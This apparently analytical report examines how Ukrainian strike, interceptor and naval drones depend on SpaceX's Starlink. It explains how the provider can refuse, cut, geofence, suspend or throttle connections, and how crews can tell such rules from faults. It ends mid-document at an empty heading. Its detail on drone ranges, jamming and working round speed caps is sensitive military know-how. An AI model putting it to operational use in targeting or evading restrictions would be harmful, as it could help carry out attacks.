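# Starlink and the power of satellite companies to stop drone strikes

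## How drones fly on a satellite link and where the human sits

Starlink is a satellite internet service that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, sells to households, businesses and governments. Thousands of satellites in low orbit carry the traffic. To connect to them, a user, vehicle or drone needs a terminal, which consists of a dish and a modem. SpaceX switched the service on over Ukraine in February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began. Within weeks, Ukrainians realised that they could put terminals on drones, according to *The Race to Replace Starlink on the Battlefield* (Pultarova and Cheshire, 2026). The Ukrainian satellite expert Volodymyr Stepanets estimates that Ukraine had about 250,000 active terminals by March 2026, 100,000 of them held by the military.

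A pilot can steer such a drone only while SpaceX's network carries the signal. Control of the network therefore brings a provider veto, which is the power to prevent or hinder a strike by refusing, cutting or slowing the connection it depends on, whoever gives the order to do so. That order may come from outside SpaceX. The company operates the network, but *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports Musk as saying that the use of Starshield, SpaceX's service for government and military customers, is up to the US government.

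### From the camera to the pilot and back

A drone over occupied southern Ukraine might have a pilot in a basement 150 km away. An onboard computer compresses the camera's picture and sends it to the satellite terminal as ordinary internet traffic. One terminal small enough for the job is the Starlink Mini, a flat panel of about 30 by 26 cm that weighs 1.16 kg and draws 25 to 40 watts. It steers its beam electronically, with no moving parts, and can track several satellites at once. Figaro, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity*, flew a Mini on an eight-rotor drone in Sicily and found that it shortened the flight time by only about 8%.

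The satellite, about 550 km up, passes the data down to a ground station, either directly or by laser through other satellites. From there the data travels over land to a point of presence, the site where Starlink's network joins the public internet, and on to the pilot's screen. When the pilot moves the stick, the command takes the same route in reverse. If the pilot is also on Starlink, the data goes up to orbit and back down a second time.

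SpaceX does not disclose how Starlink routes traffic. In *Software-Defined Internet Integration of Satellite Networks (SDISN)*, Menth, Flüchter and Haala (2026) infer from measurement studies, a patent and regulatory filings that a terminal's traffic goes through its assigned point of presence in both directions, whichever ground station handles it. They also infer that a central system computes the paths on a schedule that changes every 15 seconds. Customers cannot choose the ground station or the point of presence. Unlike a unit that flies by radio and owns the whole link, a unit that flies by Starlink owns only a dish and a screen. Its connection lasts as long as SpaceX's system keeps allotting a satellite to the terminal's area.

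Starlink's delay is short enough for a pilot to fly a drone by hand. Menth and colleagues cite a median round trip of 40 to 50 milliseconds. Figaro and colleagues usually measured less than 50 milliseconds while their drone hovered, with spikes to 140 about every 13 seconds, which they attributed mainly to handovers between beams or satellites. At 160 km/h, a drone travels about two metres in 50 milliseconds and six in 140. Geostationary satellites, the older kind, orbit about 35,800 km above the equator, so radio waves take almost half a second to bring the picture down and carry the command back. The same drone would travel 21 metres in that time.

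The Sicilian flights tested emergency communications in clear weather at an altitude of 20 metres, so they are weak evidence about combat. The link sometimes failed in the faster runs, which included sharp changes in orientation, and the researchers think this happened because the panel lost its alignment with the satellites. But speed alone does not seem to break the connection. Cook writes that a limit of 160 km/h, which appeared in October 2026, halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, so those drones had presumably stayed connected at around 320 km/h.

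### Why satellites displaced radio at longer ranges

Cheap strike drones normally send their video by radio, and the ground gets in the way. Post (2025), in *Ukraine is deploying new drones to target Russian armor beyond radio horizon*, describes the radio horizon as the distance at which the Earth's curvature blocks the video signal. Simple geometry gives a rough size for it: from a drone *h* metres up, the horizon lies about 3.6 × √*h* kilometres away. That is 100 km from an altitude of 800 metres and only 25 km from 50 metres. (A tall antenna mast adds some reach, and hills take it away.)

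A drone has to descend to hit its target, so pilots lose the picture when they need it most. One solution is final-phase guidance, onboard software that steers the drone to its target over the last stretch without an operator. Post reports that a Ukrainian group called WarBirds set up strikes this way from three kilometres out and 800 metres up, where the radio link still worked. The other solution is to relay the signal through a satellite, which let pilots control drones well past the front. Post notes that many Ukrainian drones could already fly that far in 2025, but nobody trusted them to identify their own targets.

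Jamming was the second reason. Pultarova and Cheshire write that ordinary radio control has a range of a few miles and is easy to jam. Both armies also fly drones on optical fibre, which cannot be jammed, but the cable's length limits their range. To block Starlink, a jammer needs a strong signal very close to the terminal, because the terminal can switch between thousands of moving satellites, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026). Starlink is resistant to jamming but not immune. Russian units have targeted the GPS receiver that the terminal relies on, and by July 2026 observers had spotted around ten Russian devices built to jam Starlink itself, according to The Next Web's *Russia tries to jam Starlink to counter Ukraine's long-range drones*.

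Russia has flown the Molniya, a cheap plywood drone, both with and without a Starlink terminal. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, put its range at 50 km without Starlink and more than 230 km with it, Kyiv Post reported in January 2026.

The satellite link also carries the drone's video. Figaro and colleagues measured upload speeds of 25 to 30 megabits per second from the drone, which is ample for good quality, though crowding at the front can leave a terminal with about 10. In Reuters' *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, said the antennas on naval drones help operators guide the craft and view video feeds to classify targets. Classifying is the part that bears on control of weapons, because somebody uses the information from the link to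 decide whether the ship ahead is a warship or a grain carrier.

### Which drones depend on it

Many strike drones do not use Starlink. The small quadcopters that cause most of the deaths near the trenches fly without satellites, and *What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes* (NV, 2026) reports that their pilots said the October limits had not affected them. The drones that hit oil refineries deep inside Russia use other means of communication because Starlink does not work there.

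The drones that depend on a satellite link fall in between. They fly "middle strikes", which are Ukrainian attacks on radar stations, depots, air defences and lorries well behind the front, up to about 200 km, mostly in occupied territory. The Khaki-20 is a popular model for these strikes. The heavier FP-2 can carry up to 200 kg, according to Myronyshena (2026) in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. Analysts counted 130 strikes at such ranges on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, cited that figure alongside Russia's first monthly net loss of territory in years.

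Pilots fly interceptor drones into attacking drones to destroy them. Russia now sends jet-powered attack drones in large numbers, so interceptors must be fast to reach them. Unlike strike drones, interceptors pose no risk to anyone on the ground in occupied territory, but some depend on the same satellite link.

Naval drones are unmanned boats packed with explosives. Those that raided the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in late 2022 appear to have carried optical and infrared sensors and Starlink antennas, according to RUSI's *Ukraine's Uncrewed Raid on Sevastopol and the Future of War at Sea*. Ukrainska Pravda gives the Magura V5 and Sea Baby naval drones a cruising speed of about 45 km/h and a maximum of 78 km/h. Supply drones, including large six-rotor models, drop food and ammunition to forward positions. Ground robots, also connected through Starlink, haul loads and evacuate the wounded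 at 5 to 15 km/h.

Speed also largely explains which of SpaceX's two products a drone uses. SpaceX's *Starshield* page describes Starlink as designed for consumer and commercial use and Starshield for governments, with additional encryption and optional purpose-built satellites. In Ukraine, however, Starshield consists of special accounts on Starlink terminals, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Since February 2026, ordinary terminals in Ukraine have lost their connection above a speed somewhere between 70 and 90 km/h, and the special accounts remove that limit. Germany reportedly pays for the contract, which runs to April 2027.

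A fast aircraft therefore needs Starshield, while a boat or a ground robot can mostly do without it. This fits Cook's account that Ukrainian forces use Starlink mainly for communications and data, and Starshield for interceptors and for strikes up to 125 miles from the front. The division is not strict, and Musk has accused Kyiv of using the civilian service for lethal attacks. Both kinds of account run on the same hardware, so a photograph of a dish in the wreckage cannot show which one a drone was using.

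### Where the human sits, and what a provider can do to the link

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must select or approve the target before it strikes. On a middle-strike drone that person is the remote pilot, perhaps with a commander watching the same feed. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that on some days pilots see little more than a fuel truck or a lone soldier on a motorcycle, and on others a loaded rocket launcher. Their decisions reach the drone through its satellite terminal. If the connection fails, for whatever reason, the drone is in a state called lost link. Depending on its software, it may circle, turn back, crash or carry on.

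People often speak of Starlink being "switched off", which runs together three acts with quite different effects.

Refusing means denying coverage before a mission begins. The Irish Times' *Ukraine seeks Musk's go-ahead to use Starlink-equipped drones inside Russia* (2026) reports that Kyiv asked in August 2026 for approval to use Starlink on attack drones inside Russia. In mid-October the service still did not work there. After a refusal, planners know before launch that they won't have coverage, and they can choose another target, use another drone or call off the strike.

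Cutting means ending the connection during a mission. The crew gets no chance to plan, and every armed drone in the area goes into lost link at once. Reuters' sources say Musk ordered this around Kherson in the autumn of 2022, which SpaceX disputes.

A satellite company can degrade its service without shutting it off. In October 2026, a Ukrainian corps in the south-east reported that drones flying at 110 to 120 km/h lost their connection for 10 to 20 seconds at a time, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). At those speeds, a drone covers between 300 and 670 metres before the picture returns. The pilot can slow down to keep the link, which makes the drone an easy target for air defences, or keep up speed and fly part of the way without a picture.

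The same setting can count as more than one of these. A geofence, for example, is a boundary beyond which the network does not serve a terminal. It counts as a refusal if the crew already knows where the boundary is, but as a cut if they only find out during the flight.

A satellite provider's power to stop a strike differs from a commander's because the provider controls the connection rather than the decision to fire. A commander who sees the drone's video can call off one attack because a bus has pulled up beside the target truck, then let the next drone go ahead. SpaceX describes Starlink traffic as encrypted from end to end. If that is true, the company can know a terminal's account, position and speed without seeing the drone's video. Its rules have to rely on those properties, so a speed limit can stop both a strike on an ammunition depot and the defence of a power station.

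A commander's order to abort travels over the same link as the pilot's commands, so a provider that cuts the link takes away both the pilot's control and the commander's ability to call off the strike. If the drone has already locked onto its target with final-phase guidance, it may strike anyway, with no one able to abort it.

### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

Reuters (2025) is the source for the 2022 and 2023 entries, except the launch of Starshield, and for the July 2025 outage.

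- 26 February 2022: Musk announces that Starlink is active in Ukraine, ten hours after a Ukrainian minister's public request.
- September 2022: Musk, by his own later account, rejects a Ukrainian request for coverage ahead of an attack on Russian ships in Crimea.
- About 30 September 2022: Musk orders coverage cut in areas including Kherson, according to three people familiar with the order; SpaceX calls the report inaccurate.
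- December 2022: SpaceX unveils Starshield, as SatNews (2022) reports.
- February 2023: SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, says that the company has taken steps to keep Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks.
- Mid-2023: The Pentagon signs an agreement to pay for Starlink coverage in Ukraine.
- December 2024: News emerges that Ukraine has access to Starshield, according to Militarnyi.
- February 2025: The United States threatens to cut off Starlink unless Ukraine signs a minerals deal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026).
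- 24 July 2025: A software fault takes Starlink down worldwide for several hours, including along the front.
- 29 January 2026: Ukraine's defence minister says that he has approached SpaceX about Russian drones on Starlink; a temporary speed cap follows, as told in Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use*.
- Early February 2026: SpaceX begins deactivating terminals in Ukraine that nobody has registered with the Ukrainian authorities, according to Carnegie Politika (2026).
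- August 2026: Kyiv seeks approval to fly Starlink-equipped attack drones inside Russia.
- 14 October 2026: Ukrainian drones on Starshield accounts begin losing their connection at speed, without warning.
- 24 October 2026: President Volodymyr Zelenskyy says that the earlier speeds are back, in Associated Press' *Ukraine's Starlink satellite speeds restored after a week of front-line disruption* (2026); Musk's explanation, "We simply enforced our terms", appears in Zoria (2026), in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*.
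- 12 November 2026: Zelenskyy's statement that the restrictions have returned and are hampering interceptor drones appears in Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026).
- 27 November 2026: A senior member of the Ukrainian military tells the Kyiv Independent that the speed cap applies only over Russian-occupied territory, as Myronyshena reports.

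## How a satellite operator can refuse, cut or slow a drone's connection

To keep a moving dish in contact with moving satellites, Starlink has to track which terminal is connected, where it is and which account pays for it. SpaceX can use the same information to block a drone. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from SpaceX's patents and support pages, and from researchers who have measured the connection from terminals on roofs, cars and ships.

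### How a terminal joins the network

A terminal that has just powered up must first find a satellite. The trade site Army Technology describes a SpaceX patent in which the terminal searches the sky, then uses a particular part of its radio signal to send a request to join.

The network then checks whether the terminal may connect. SpaceX does not disclose its procedure, but *Comprehensive Survey towards Security Authentication Methods for Satellite Communication Systems* (2025) describes the general one. The customer registers the terminal's identity with a server on the ground, which issues cryptographic keys for it. When the terminal connects, it sends its encrypted identity to the server through the satellite, which only relays the message. The server decrypts the identity and issues a key for the session if it matches the register. If Starlink works in roughly this way, a drone's access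 depends on a database entry that SpaceX can edit at any time.

A Starlink dish without a subscription can still use the satellite link to reach Starlink's website and billing system, according to *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (Zhao, Baude and colleagues, 2026). So SpaceX can block the rest of a customer's traffic while the radio link stays up.

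The terminal also has to determine its own location. It uses GPS and similar systems, and can work out a rough position from Starlink's own signals. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Starlink to End Access to ‘Starlink PNT’ Service* (2026), the Starlink method works even when someone is jamming or faking GPS signals, and its accuracy has improved from 100 metres a few years ago to about 20. SpaceX has since stopped showing these positions to users. *Toward Pseudorange-Based PNT with Starlink* (Morgan, Komodromos and colleagues, 2026) says that Starlink uses its internal positioning to help terminals join the network. SpaceX therefore presumably still has the data, and may soon detect a crew that feeds a dish false GPS coordinates.

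The terminal's position determines its cell, a patch of ground about 20 km across that stays fixed while the satellites pass over. A SpaceX patent from June 2026, *System and method for selecting among multiple satellite network paths*, describes how the 15-second schedule could work, with a central service assigning satellites to each cell for each slot and sending terminals the schedule five to ten minutes ahead. Menth and colleagues warn that the working network may differ from the patent. Handovers happen worldwide at the 12th, 27th, 42nd and 57th second of every minute, and each one interrupts the connection for about 50 milliseconds. A drone flying at 160 km/h crosses a cell in seven and a half minutes at most, so the network has to keep assigning it to new cells on a long flight.

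The terminal has some freedom within the schedule. The patent has the central service name at least two candidate satellites for each slot, and a terminal that loses one can switch to another without waiting for instructions. Zhao and colleagues saw terminals switch like this on about 500 km of roads in the American Midwest, when bridges and trees blocked the sky. But the terminal can only choose among satellites that SpaceX's system has offered it. If the system offers none, the drone has no link. (Because schedules go out minutes ahead, a cut that worked only by withholding satellites might be slow to take effect. The patent also allows for central instructions sent straight to a terminal, which could act sooner.)

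### Geofences

A geofence compares a terminal's position with a map. How closely it can follow a border or front line depends on where in the system SpaceX applies it.

A crude way to cut a drone's connection is to leave its whole cell without a beam. Altagrove's online dashboard explains one Starlink status code as meaning that the terminal is in a cell that "will not get beams". A cell 20 km across covers roughly 300 square kilometres, and everyone inside it loses service together. Opposing trenches are often much less than 20 km apart, so a boundary made of cells would either cut off some Ukrainian units or serve some Russian ones.

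SpaceX could also leave the beam on and disable individual terminals by their position, which would allow a boundary accurate to tens of metres. A Starlink support page lists alerts that seem to cover both methods, one for a blocked cell and another for a terminal that has moved to a country where Starlink is not enabled or the plan does not apply. The method SpaceX uses along the front in Ukraine does not seem to be public.

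Starlink's geofences have failed in the past. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s Starlink Terminals Are Falling Into the Wrong Hands* (2024) describes traders selling and activating kits in places where Starlink had no agreement to operate, including Yemen. American and Norwegian regulators told the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, that Starlink might be unable to geofence its service in Iran. Yet Altagrove's *It took Uganda just 24 hours to switch off illegal Starlink terminals* reports that SpaceX disabled terminals in Uganda within a day of the government's request. That speed makes a technical obstacle seem unlikely. SpaceX can probably enforce boundaries quite well but has not always chosen to.

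A geofence cuts off the wrong users mostly when its boundary is out of date. The boundary changes only when someone edits it, so a unit that advances five kilometres into a blocked area loses its connection just as the enemy would. Jamming may also cause mistakes by preventing a terminal from establishing its position. Starlink lists an alert called "disabled unknown location" without defining it, but the name suggests that such a terminal could lose service even where service is allowed.

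### Account suspensions and whitelists

An operator needs only the identity of a terminal or account to suspend its service. Suspension is the most precise control, because SpaceX can disable one dish and leave the one beside it running. SpaceX can also suspend many terminals at once. Forrester (2025), in *Starlink disconnects users in Myanmar*, reports that it disabled about 2,500 terminals in Myanmar, where it did not yet offer service and smugglers had brought in the equipment. Lauren Dreyer, a SpaceX vice-president, said the company continually works to identify violations of its rules and of the law.

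A Starlink account does not show who is using the terminal. If soldiers capture a working terminal, its account stays in good standing until somebody reports the loss. SpaceX could just as easily cut off a Ukrainian unit by mistake. Many units get terminals outside the military supply system, and one service member told Euromaidan Press that half the equipment was "off the books", registered in whoever's name. Starlink lists unpaid invoices as a reason for disabling a terminal. Its ordinary rules also restrict a dish that has been abroad too long until it returns to its home country and is active there for at least 24 hours. Unless SpaceX makes exceptions, a volunteer's expired bank card in Warsaw could ground a drone near Zaporizhzhia.

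Normally a terminal works unless SpaceX suspends it, but under a whitelist, a terminal in the area doesn't work until someone approves it. Ukraine wanted a whitelist against Russian drones in February 2026 because it would block enemy terminals that nobody had identified, which suspensions miss. A whitelist also disconnects friendly terminals that nobody has registered.

The list therefore needs to be complete and accurate. Euromaidan Press reports that earlier attempts to register the army's terminals ran into trouble because soldiers feared their commanders would take the equipment. Another service member worried about errors in SpaceX's systems. A whitelist also gives some of the provider's power to the government that keeps it. Ukraine's defence ministry can now have one of its own units disconnected by leaving a terminal off the list, though only SpaceX can make the disconnection.

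### Speed caps and throttling

To enforce a speed cap, the network compares a terminal's speed with a limit attached to its account. Even rough positions are enough for this. If the network had only two positions taken 15 seconds apart, each wrong by 20 metres in opposite directions, the measured speed would be off by 40 metres per 15 seconds, or just under 10 km/h. Satellite-navigation receivers are normally more accurate than this, so SpaceX can probably enforce a cap quite precisely.

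Starlink has applied speed caps to civilian customers for years. The Mobile Internet Resource Center, which advises people who live in vans and boats, described an early firmware update that disconnected consumer terminals above about 10 mph (16 km/h) and reconnected them below that speed. More recently, Starlink lowered the limit on its Roam and Priority plans from 450 mph to 100 mph (about 160 km/h). According to the center, the change was aimed at private pilots, who can now buy a 300 mph plan for $250 a month or a 450 mph plan for $1,000 a month, each including 20 gigabytes of data.

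The speed cap on the pilots' dishes is set by the service plan, not by the dishes' ability to track satellites, and customers can pay to raise it. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (2025) studied the service on airliners, which fly several times faster than a strike drone. Airliners use a special aviation terminal, so the private pilots are a better comparison for drones, but in both cases the connection holds at speeds far above the cap.

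The civilian limit is also the speed at which Ukrainian drones reportedly began to lose their link in October 2026 (Marszałkowski, 2026, *Starlink limit hits Ukraine’s drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX*). This suggests, but does not prove, that SpaceX applied a standard setting to accounts it had previously exempted.

Speed is weak evidence of who is flying or why. In early 2026, a cap meant for Russian drones also affected Ukrainian users, whose terminals Starlink flagged for moving too fast, according to Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*. If SpaceX measures speed over the ground, wind can also determine whether a drone breaks the cap. A drone flying at 140 km/h through the air would exceed a 160 km/h cap with a 25 km/h tailwind, but stay well under it when flying back against the same wind.

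SpaceX can also slow the data, which engineers call throttling. In *Edge-Side Fingerprints of Service Tiering and Quota Throttling in Starlink*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) switched one terminal in Cambridge, England, between plans over 232.8 hours. The median download speed was 154 megabits per second on normal service. It fell to 0.9 megabits per second after the terminal used up its data allowance. The median round-trip delay rose only from 25 to 35 milliseconds.

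If SpaceX throttled a drone's uploads in the same way (the Cambridge team tested downloads), the pilot's commands would still arrive almost at once because they need very little data. The pilot could steer the drone but would have poorer video with which to identify the target. That could be worse for human control of the weapon than cutting the connection entirely, because the drone would remain usable and the crew might be tempted to strike despite the poor video.

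### What a dropout or a slower flight costs

The dropouts of October 2026 lasted 10 to 20 seconds, so Ukrainian drones flying at 110 to 120 km/h travelled about 306 to 667 metres unguided. A lorry travelling at 60 km/h covers 170 to 330 metres in that time, so when the picture returns, the pilot has to find the lorry again and check that it is the same one. This is a nuisance on a long approach over empty fields, but in the last half-kilometre the drone may arrive before the picture returns.

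If the crew obeys a speed cap, air defences have more time to find the drone and shoot it down. For a target 200 km away, halving the speed from an illustrative 320 km/h to 160 km/h doubles that time, from 37.5 minutes to 75.

The slower drone takes twice as long, so in effect it has to survive the same danger twice. If the chance of being shot down is the same in every minute and 80% of drones survive the fast flight, then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, survive the slow one. Losses nearly double, from 20% to 36%. If half survive the fast flight, a quarter survive the slow one. The actual increase in losses could be larger, because real air defences are not spread evenly along a route and a slow drone is also easier to hit in any given minute.

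Crews can recover some of this time by flying part of the route without the link. A drone that flew the first 150 km at 320 km/h without a connection and the last 50 km at 160 km/h with one would arrive after about 47 minutes, but nobody would be watching it for the first 28 minutes. The cap gives crews a reason to fly with less human supervision, even though some might welcome it as a restraint on weapons.

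### What the operator cannot see

Besides a terminal's account, position and speed, SpaceX must record how much data it uses, because some plans charge by the gigabyte. A steady upload from a dish moving at 150 km/h towards the front would strongly suggest that someone is flying a drone, but it would not show what the drone is for. The record could be the same whether the drone is carrying explosives to an ammunition depot, photographing a radar station, or heading for a bus that its pilot has mistaken for an army lorry.

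SpaceX can make its rules more precise by combining account type, location and speed. One existing Starlink alert applies to a router in a blocked country only if it is "not moving fast", probably so that airliners can cross such countries without losing their internet. SpaceX could similarly cap speeds over occupied territory without restricting interceptor drones over Kyiv. This would prevent many of the worst mistakes, but SpaceX still could not distinguish between two flights with the same type of account in the same place and at the same speed.

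Ukraine could tell SpaceX which terminals it has fitted to interceptors and which to strike drones, but SpaceX would have to rely on Ukraine's word, and crews could move a terminal from one drone to another. SpaceX could also demand flight plans or video, but it would then be taking part in choosing targets rather than just running a network. Without that information, it can block categories of flight but cannot identify the rare strike that should not go ahead.

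### Telling a rule from a fault

Crews who lose a connection in combat rarely know why. The drone may have tilted too far, a jammer may be nearby, or SpaceX may have changed a setting. A few observations can help them tell whether SpaceX restricted the connection or something else interrupted it.

| What to look at | Points to a rule | Points to a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The link drops at the same speed each time and returns below it | Failures occur at many speeds |
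| Place | Failures begin at a fixed line, such as a border | Failures are worldwide, or follow the area of one ground site |
| Account | Two dishes side by side behave differently | Both fail together |
| Terminal's own alert | "Moving too fast" or "cell is blocked" | "Service outage", or an endless search for satellites |
| Data rate | A flat ceiling that lasts | Speeds that rise and fall |

Each of these can mislead on its own. Fast drones tilt more and turn harder, so a terminal that loses its link at high speed may have lost its view of the satellites. In a fair test, the drone would speed up gradually in level flight, far from any jammer, and carry a second terminal on a different type of account. A boundary can also appear without the operator intending it. Menth and colleagues cite a finding that Starlink's site in Sofia serves users in 29 regions of Europe, Asia and Africa, so a failure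 there could cut service in one area but not in the area next to it.

The length of a dropout is limited evidence of whether the operator caused it. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (2026) found that most outages lasted a second or less, which makes dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds look suspicious. But one ship, berthed beside a bridge in Dubrovnik, lost its link for about six seconds and recovered only at the next scheduled handover. Handovers come every 15 seconds, so an ordinary blockage at a bad moment could last nearly as long as some of the dropouts in Ukraine. The drones' speeds don't settle the matter either, since 110 to 120 km/h is well below a cap of 160 km/h. Evidence that the dropouts stopped when the drones slowed down would count for much more than their length.

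Throttling is easier to recognise. Wang and colleagues compared the download rate the terminal reported internally with the rate a user got. The ratio stayed near 10.7 on normal service, but its median rose to about 18 and 22 under the two low-speed plans. None of 20 ordinary dips in speed raised the ratio that far. The researchers tested a single terminal with a clear view of the sky, so their exact figures may not apply to a drone. The slowdown began several minutes after the allowance ran out, so if a crew's connection slows in mid-flight, the cause may be an account change that happened before launch.

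The worldwide outage of 24 July 2025 is an example of a fault. At about 19:13 UTC, terminals began to lose service on every continent that the network monitoring company ThousandEyes was watching. Many searched endlessly for a satellite. Others reached a ground station, but their traffic went no further, and a few connected briefly before failing again. In *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), ThousandEyes argues that broken satellites would have made service problems come and go as they passed overhead, since each satellite circles the Earth in 91 to 95 minutes. Instead, every region failed at once and stayed down for about two and a half hours. Service then returned in patches, with no clear regional order.

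This pointed to the central software that directs the satellites and terminals. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice-president for Starlink engineering, confirmed it the same day, blaming a "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network". According to an industry report that ThousandEyes cites, SpaceX later told resellers that the trouble arose during a software upgrade to ground computers. Clark (2025) writes in *Starlink kept me connected to the Internet without fail—until Thursday* that the outage was the longest widespread one since Starlink opened to consumers, and that it also hit military users.

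The outage cut connections regardless of a terminal's speed or its position relative to the front line, and it affected SpaceX's military customers too. Outside experts at first considered both a cyberattack and a botched update as possible causes. The central software that failed that evening also carries out deliberate restrictions, so an intentional worldwide shutdown could have looked much the same in its first minutes.

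The tests can show that a rule is in force, but not that anyone meant it to stop a particular drone. This limit matters more than the previous one for the question of who holds the veto. An engineer who attaches the wrong plan to a group of accounts produces the same sharp speed threshold as an executive who orders a cap. Telling the two apart would require SpaceX's internal records, or at least its explanation. Crews can log their own speed, position and time of failure rather than rely on the terminal, because SpaceX writes the software that displays the alerts and has already removed one source of position data from users' screens.

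## What the terms of service and government contracts allow

SpaceX has the technical means to block a drone, but whether it has the right to do so depends on contracts. The company publishes its terms for ordinary Starlink customers, while the agreements that cover Starshield in Ukraine remain unpublished. Much of the argument about what SpaceX may do there therefore relies on terms written for households and businesses.

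### Weapons in the published terms

In its US terms of service, Starlink describes its kits and service as commercial products for users such as schools, hospitals, businesses and government organisations. It adds that Starlink is "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry". *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the same sentence from the company's website in October 2026.

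That sentence describes what the product is for, without directly forbidding anything. SpaceX does directly forbid customers to install or use a kit on "an aircraft of any kind" without its written consent, which involves signing further terms. US law treats drones as aircraft, so this ban gives SpaceX a stronger basis for disconnecting a flying drone than the weapons clause does. But the ban also applies to a drone carrying blood to a field hospital, and it does not cover naval drones. A customer may use Starlink on a moving boat if SpaceX has approved that model of kit for use in motion and has the country's permission. SpaceX might therefore have to rely on the weapons clause to disconnect a boat full of explosives.

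On 24 October 2026, Musk wrote that using Starlink for offensive drone strikes was "explicitly a violation of the terms of use" and that the service was limited to "civilian or defensive use", Silverman reports. Ten days earlier, he had called offensive military action inappropriate for a commercial company, according to Reuters' *What is Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink?* (2026).

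The published sentence on Starlink's intended use does not distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons. An interceptor drone is a defensive weapon, so it falls outside that intended use just as a strike drone does. Musk's rule, by contrast, allows Starlink on interceptors but not on strike drones.

Musk may have been describing a policy SpaceX follows when it decides whom to disconnect or a separate agreement with Ukraine, or he may have misremembered the terms. A policy seems most likely, because SpaceX's president had made the same distinction more than three years earlier.

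Ukrainian officials disputed the accusation. Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Zelenskyy, replied that long-standing restrictions on the civilian service made offensive use impossible (Gatopoulos, 2026, *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service*). That is probably an overstatement, because a naval drone at cruising speed stays under the speed cap on ordinary terminals. But the drones that lost their link in October were fast ones on Starshield accounts, so a breach of the civilian terms by slower craft would not explain the outage.

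### The wording since 2023

Shotwell, SpaceX's president, spoke about Ukrainian drones at a conference in Washington in February 2023. Reuters quotes her as saying, "Our intent was never to have them use it for offensive purposes." She said SpaceX could act, and had acted, to prevent such use, but did not say how. Reuters could not establish whether the reported shutdown around Kherson was one of those actions.

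Her statement is strong evidence that SpaceX was willing to restrict strikes, since the company had little reason to invent it, but it does not show how SpaceX did so. Soon afterwards Mykhailo Fedorov, then a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, acknowledged that Starlink could geofence its coverage and said that all the terminals in Ukraine were working properly. Both claims could be true if the terminals worked normally on Ukraine's side of a boundary and lost service beyond it.

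The weapons sentence was in the terms by 13 February 2023, when a note from Twitter's crowd-sourced fact-checking programme quoted it word for word (Birdwatch Archive, *Birdwatch Note Rating*, 2023). It was then in section 9.5, and by 2025 it had moved to section 8.5. SpaceX therefore seems to have renumbered the clause without rewriting it, and Musk's accusation in 2026 did not rest on new wording. The note does not show whether the clause already existed in 2022, when Ukrainians first put terminals on drones.

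SpaceX words the rule slightly differently for US government buyers. Its *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule FSS Price List* (2025) describes Starlink as not intended for "direct use" with weapons or comparable "military end-uses". The word "direct" could matter, because a terminal bolted to a strike drone is in direct use with a weapon, whereas one that sends target coordinates to an artillery battery arguably is not. The price list recommends ordinary Starlink for first responders, general communications and troops' recreation, and suggests Starshield to buyers with military needs.

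### Export controls and sanctions

The weapons sentence sits under a heading about product modifications and export controls, which may explain why it covers defensive weapons. The United States regulates arms exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and exports of items with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Starlink warns in its terms that custom modifications for military purposes may bring a kit under either set of rules. Anyone would then need the US government's permission to export, support or use that kit outside the United States.

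Under these rules, a product's classification often depends on what its maker designed it for. A company that sells dishes in more than a hundred countries therefore has good reason to state that it did not design them for weapons, whether offensive or defensive. If this reading is right, the clause is mainly meant to protect Starlink's status as a civilian product, and Musk was using it for something else.

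Export controls give SpaceX a reason to refuse to connect a drone. If a Ukrainian workshop rebuilds a terminal to fit inside a wing, SpaceX could argue that keeping it connected would be unlicensed support for a military product. The terms of service also allow the company to deny technical support for modified equipment and to end the agreement because of the modification. The export-control argument is weaker if a crew straps an unaltered Starlink Mini to a drone. It is weaker still if the US government has already approved the use, because the decision to permit it is the government's.

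Sanctions give SpaceX a stronger legal basis for refusing service in Crimea. A US executive order of December 2014 bars American companies from supplying goods, services or technology there without authorisation. An order of February 2022 extended similar restrictions to the self-proclaimed republics in Donetsk and Luhansk. Starlink's terms also forbid customers to divert equipment or service to places or uses that sanctions prohibit. Without authorisation, SpaceX could refuse to switch on coverage for a naval attack at Sevastopol because the sanctions prohibited it.

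The sanctions apply by location, so without a licence they would be a legal obstacle to a hospital's connection in Crimea as well as a naval drone's. Neither order names Kherson, so the sanctions cannot explain a cut there. The US government can license exceptions, so SpaceX does not have the final decision. The sanctions also don't show why Musk refused the Ukrainian request near Crimea, because a legal ban and a fear of escalation would each have led him to refuse.

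SpaceX hardly needs either argument to refuse service for attacks inside Russia, where it does not sell Starlink. Its terms authorise service only at the location on the customer's order or at others the company approves, and Reuters noted in 2025 that Starlink had no licence to operate in Russia.

### Who paid, and who is the customer

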